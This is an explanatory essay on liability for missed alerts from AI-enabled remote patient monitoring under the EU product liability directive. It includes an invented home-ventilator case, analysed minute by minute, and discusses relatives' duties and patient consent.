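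The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including cloud software, as a product and makes its maker liable for defects without proof of negligence. It also covers a monitoring service that depends on a product's sensors, if the product's maker controls the service. The harms covered include death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. As corrected in May 2026, the directive applies to products placed on the market on or after 9 December 2026.

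Each EU country has to put these rules into its own law. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the German version covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. According to slides by the German medical technology association, BVMed (2026), products sold before that date stay under the old law. One bedroom could therefore contain a ventilator under the old rules and an alert filter under the new ones. An update that substantially changes older software can bring it under the new rules.

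Under the European Union's directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent harm, courts must consider any failure to do so. The directive's introductory recitals give a smoke alarm as an example, and a low-oxygen alert has the same kind of purpose. The recitals set particularly high expectations for life-sustaining devices. They also state that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a product can be defective if it becomes unsafe when the internet connection fails.

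However, a missed deterioration does not automatically prove that a product is defective. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and the existence of a better product does not prove a defect on its own. Suppose a maker states that its alarm catches 80% of deteriorations. A patient whose deterioration it missed could argue that nobody expects an alarm to fail so often. The maker could reply that no available alarm does better, and that without it the nurse would have had no warning. Courts have yet to decide how the new rules apply to such a case.

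### Evidence and presumed defects

Patients can rarely see how an alert filter works, so the directive makes evidence easier to obtain. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the evidence in an understandable form, which matters if it is a log with a million lines.

The court must presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose this evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. Under the recitals, a product that lacks a legally required logging function breaks a safety rule. If a defect is established and the injury is typical of it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury.

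Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove a defect or its causal role. The claimant then need only show that the defect or causal role is likely. The recitals list machine learning as one source of such difficulty, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI works. The maker can challenge any of these presumptions with evidence.

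These rules help less if the records are gone. A claimant has three years to start proceedings from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who is liable, and usually no more than ten years from when the product went on sale. But a court can order a company to disclose only the evidence it has. The AI Act's minimum for keeping logs is six months, so a family that asks a year later may find that the log of the incident no longer exists.

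The directive mainly concerns manufacturers, but a hospital counts as one if it develops an alarm for its own use. A hospital can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying someone else's product and putting it into service. National law still governs claims over staffing or a nurse's decisions. The Commission had proposed separate rules on AI liability but withdrew them in February 2025, according to Lexis+.

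### The clinician who can override

Many lawyers and clinicians think whoever makes the final decision should remain responsible for it. De Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, explain that under Italian law doctors cannot delegate their central role in decisions. Doctors who use AI must also check whether its advice is reliable and suits the patient. A doctor can be negligent by following the software uncritically or by refusing a validated tool without good reason.

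The best argument for this position is that a clinician has information the software lacks, such as that the patient sounded confused on the phone. A nurse who could always blame the software would also have less reason to question it. But this argument works only if the nurse has seen the alert and has the time and authority to act, so it doesn't apply to alerts that a filter withheld without the nurse's knowledge.

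The nurse may still get the blame because their part is the easiest to see. A log might show that a named nurse opened an alert six minutes late, while the decision to give that nurse 30 patients is recorded in the minutes of a meeting months earlier. Investigators can look beyond the last person involved, as the coroner did after the death of Asher Sinclair.

One useful check is whether another competent nurse with the same screen and workload would probably have done the same. If so, disciplining the first nurse will not protect the next patient. If most nurses would have called an ambulance, the nurse who did not bears some responsibility. De Lazzaro and colleagues also accept that clinicians may be unable to evaluate an opaque model fully, and that hospitals and manufacturers share responsibility.

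### The maker of a system that users cannot inspect

In *KI in der Pflege*, a lecture for an Austrian event on nursing and law, Schimböck (2026) points out that humans are supposed to make the final decision even though the organisations that use AI usually cannot see the whole system and don't know what data it was trained on. Staff in Bern, for example, had not noticed BEACON's flaw with old blood tests. The maker is much better placed to find such a flaw, and it can spread the cost of compensation across all its customers.

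However, the maker does not choose the patients or the staffing, and hospitals often adjust the settings. If the maker had to pay for every missed event, it would also have a reason to send too many alerts. Suppose a miss does 20 times as much harm as a needless alert. It is then best to send an alert when the probability of an event is above about 5%. If the maker had to pay for all the harm from misses but only a tenth of the harm from needless alerts, the best cut-off for the maker would be 0.1/20.1, or about 0.5%, and families and nurses would suffer the extra alarms.

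The maker should be responsible for hidden flaws and for performance claims that turn out to be false, but not for every missed alert. A hospital can also use its contract to limit how often the system alerts, so that the maker cannot protect itself simply by alerting more.

### The hospital that sets limits and staffing

The hospital usually has the most control over how the parts of the service work together. It decides which patients can go home, how many of them one nurse watches and what happens when that nurse is busy. It can make one contractor responsible for the sensors and another for the night desk, but only the hospital can check that every task has been assigned to someone. An injured patient also benefits from having one organisation to approach, rather than having to work out which of four companies caused the delay.

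The main objection to making a hospital pay for every hidden flaw in a complex model is that a hospital with a few home patients a month cannot test the model properly. It might close its programme, and its patients would then face the risks of a hospital stay. In home intensive care, there may be no hospital running the service. The home nursing service sets the rota, and whoever pays for the care influences how many hours the rota covers.

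The organisation that runs the service could reasonably answer to the patient first, by explaining what happened and handling the claim. It could then recover money from the manufacturer if the product was defective. This would require contracts that give the hospital access to logs and test results. Small hospitals may need to negotiate these contracts together.

### An optimal level of risk

Nabi, Staynings and colleagues (2025) treat the matter as a policy problem in *Understanding the Risks and Benefits of Implementing AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Systems*. They distinguish acceptable risk, which is what society is willing to tolerate, from optimal risk, the level at which the costs of reducing risk further balance the benefits. They want policymakers to aim for the optimal level, since no system is free of risk and rejecting AI monitoring would also mean giving up its benefits.

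The paper's main practical example is Vent.io, a model that predicts which patients will need a ventilator. Its plan called for retraining if its AUC fell below a set level. When its performance dropped on data from another hospital system, retraining restored it. This is a good way to manage a known risk, but the paper is a conceptual argument with no new data, and much of it concerns cyberattacks. Its remark that the burden has shifted towards manufacturers is mainly about security rules.

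An optimal level of risk also does not determine who should pay when somebody is injured. Suppose a second night nurse would cost a hospital €300,000 a year and prevent one severe brain injury every five years. If such an injury costs €3 million in care and lost quality of life, the nurse prevents €600,000 of harm a year and is worth hiring. But if only one injured patient in four wins compensation, the hospital saves €150,000 a year and has a financial reason not to hire. Society can accept that some injuries will happen and still compensate everyone who suffers one, which would also bring the hospital's incentives closer to the optimum.

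### One missed alert, minute by minute

An invented case, set in an EU country, shows how these positions work together. A woman who cannot move or speak depends on a ventilator at home. Her care plan requires a nurse who stays awake all night. At 18.00 the home nursing service texts her husband that the nurse is ill and it has no replacement. He agrees to cover the night shift, although he has been up since 06.00.

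Her oximeter also sends readings to a remote desk, where a contractor's nurse watches 30 patients for the hospital. A filter that went on sale in 2027 holds back alerts it classifies as false. Its maker has tested it only on people who breathe without a tube. The hospital chose the filter's strongest setting after its nurses complained about the number of alerts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.10 | Mucus partly blocks the tube. Oxygen saturation falls to 86%, and the filter holds back the alert as a loose probe |
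| 2.14 | The ventilator's alarm sounds, but the husband sleeps through it in the next room |
| 2.30 | Saturation reaches 74%, and the filter lets an alert through while the nurse is on the phone to another patient |
| 2.36 | The nurse opens the alert and calls the husband twice, but he does not answer |
| 2.40 | The nurse calls an ambulance |
| 2.55 | The crew clears the tube. The woman survives with brain damage |

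Changing one failure at a time suggests that the missing night nurse mattered most, followed by the filter. A trained nurse awake in the room could probably have cleared the tube by 2.16, 39 minutes before the crew actually arrived. If the filter had let the first alert through and the monitoring nurse had been free, the crew would have arrived at 2.29, 26 minutes earlier than they did. If the monitoring nurse had opened the alert at 2.30 and then taken the same steps, the crew would have arrived only six minutes earlier.

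Removing the filter for all 30 patients would have made alerts wait longer for a response. If alerts came at random and the nurse dealt with them in order, spending ten minutes on each, the average wait would be about ten minutes with 95 alerts a day, as with the Boston threshold alarms. With 23 a day, as with the machine-learning alarm, it would be about one minute. The hospital therefore had a good reason to use a filter, but not to use its strongest setting on a patient unlike those in the tests.

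| Party | What it knew | What it could have done | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter's maker | It had not tested the filter on ventilated patients | Test it on them, or block its use for them | Test reports, log of suppressed alerts |
| Hospital | The limits of the tests and the patient's condition | Exempt her from the filter | Settings history, minutes of the decision |
| Monitoring contractor | Two alerts could come at once | Send waiting alerts to a second person | Rota, times in the alert queue |
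| Remote nurse | Nothing about her until 2.30 | End the other call, if the screen showed the new alert | Phone and screen logs |
| Home nursing service | No nurse would come that night | Find cover or arrange a hospital bed | Rota, care plan, text messages |
| Husband | He was tired and alone | Refuse, or sleep beside the ventilator | Text messages, training record |
| Patient | Her husband was taking the night | Very little | Care plan, consent form |

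The nursing service bears the most responsibility. It knew eight hours in advance that the plan had failed, and texting a tired relative was not an adequate replacement. There is also a strong case against the hospital over the filter setting. The remote nurse is probably not at fault, because most nurses would have been equally slow with another patient on the line. At 23 alerts a day, alerts would take up only about 16% of the nurse's time, so 30 patients is not obviously too many, but the contractor should have planned for two alerts at once.

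Under the new directive, the woman could also claim against the filter's maker. The maker might argue that her husband slept through an alarm, but that would not reduce what it owes her, because liability for a defective product does not fall when a third party's omission contributed to the harm. Her own fault could reduce it, but she was unable to act. The maker would have a better defence if the hospital had ignored clear instructions not to use the filter for ventilated patients, though a court could still ask whether such use was foreseeable.

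The log of suppressed alerts would probably change who is blamed. Without it, the remote desk's record begins at 2.30, and the most visible failure is a nurse's six-minute delay in opening an alert. The ventilator's own log should show the alarm at 2.14 if its clock is right. If the clock runs 20 minutes slow, the alarm appears to have sounded before the tube was blocked. Somebody should save all the logs and compare the clocks on the first day, before a device goes back into use and overwrites its memory.

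### Relatives as unpaid responders

The husband's position raises the question of whether a service may give relatives clinical duties by default. The practical argument for doing so is that he is in the home anyway and might go without training if the service waited for his formal agreement. Most relatives would also want to know how to help.

That is a good reason to offer all relatives training, but it does not justify counting them as staff. A nurse works a shift, has colleagues to call and can resign. A husband who has cared for his wife all day can't safely promise, even in writing, to wake at night. A service that allows her home only if he covers the nights does not give him a free choice, because he may feel unable to refuse if that means she has to stay in hospital.

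A relative should therefore take on duties only under a specific agreement that lists the tasks, hours and training. It should name the person who takes over when the relative is ill or asleep, and let the relative hand duties back without the patient losing care. The software should follow this agreement. If the relative has agreed to respond only until 23.00, later alerts should go to someone else, although the ventilator's own alarm must still sound.

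A hospital might use such an agreement in court as proof that responding was the relative's job. The agreement should therefore state that he helps voluntarily and that the service remains responsible for cover. He would of course do what he could in an emergency, but that does not oblige him to be available every night.

### What consent to monitoring should cover

Patients can agree to monitoring only if they know what it will and will not do. Many will assume a sensor means somebody is watching. The service should tell them what hours a person sees the alerts, how many patients that person covers, and how long help usually takes to arrive. It should also tell them that software may hold back alerts, and explain how often the software misses real deterioration and what happens if the connection fails.

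A short statement can cover the essentials, for example: "One nurse watches 30 patients at night. The software misses about two in ten emergencies. If you feel worse, call us even if the screen looks normal." The figures must come from patients like the one signing, so a service without such figures should say that it doesn't know.

Consent should also cover who can see the data and how long the service keeps it. Relatives and nurses need to give their own consent to being recorded, since the patient cannot consent for them. A patient should be able to refuse an optional camera and still get the nurse. In hospital-at-home, the patient should also be able to choose a hospital bed instead, because consent means little without that option.

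De Lazzaro and colleagues note that patients in intensive care often consent later or through a representative, so hospitals need to provide clear information about their use of AI. Many patients ventilated at home cannot speak but can decide for themselves, and the team should give them the time and communication aids to do so. The team should ask for consent again when something important changes, such as the filter's settings or the number of nights without a nurse.

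A patient's signature does not excuse a badly run service. The EU directive forbids contracts that limit a maker's liability to an injured person, and a patient who accepts a known error rate has not agreed to careless staffing. If the woman in the invented case had signed a form about missed alerts, she would have accepted that software can fail, but not that her nurse could be absent for the night with nobody awake to take over.
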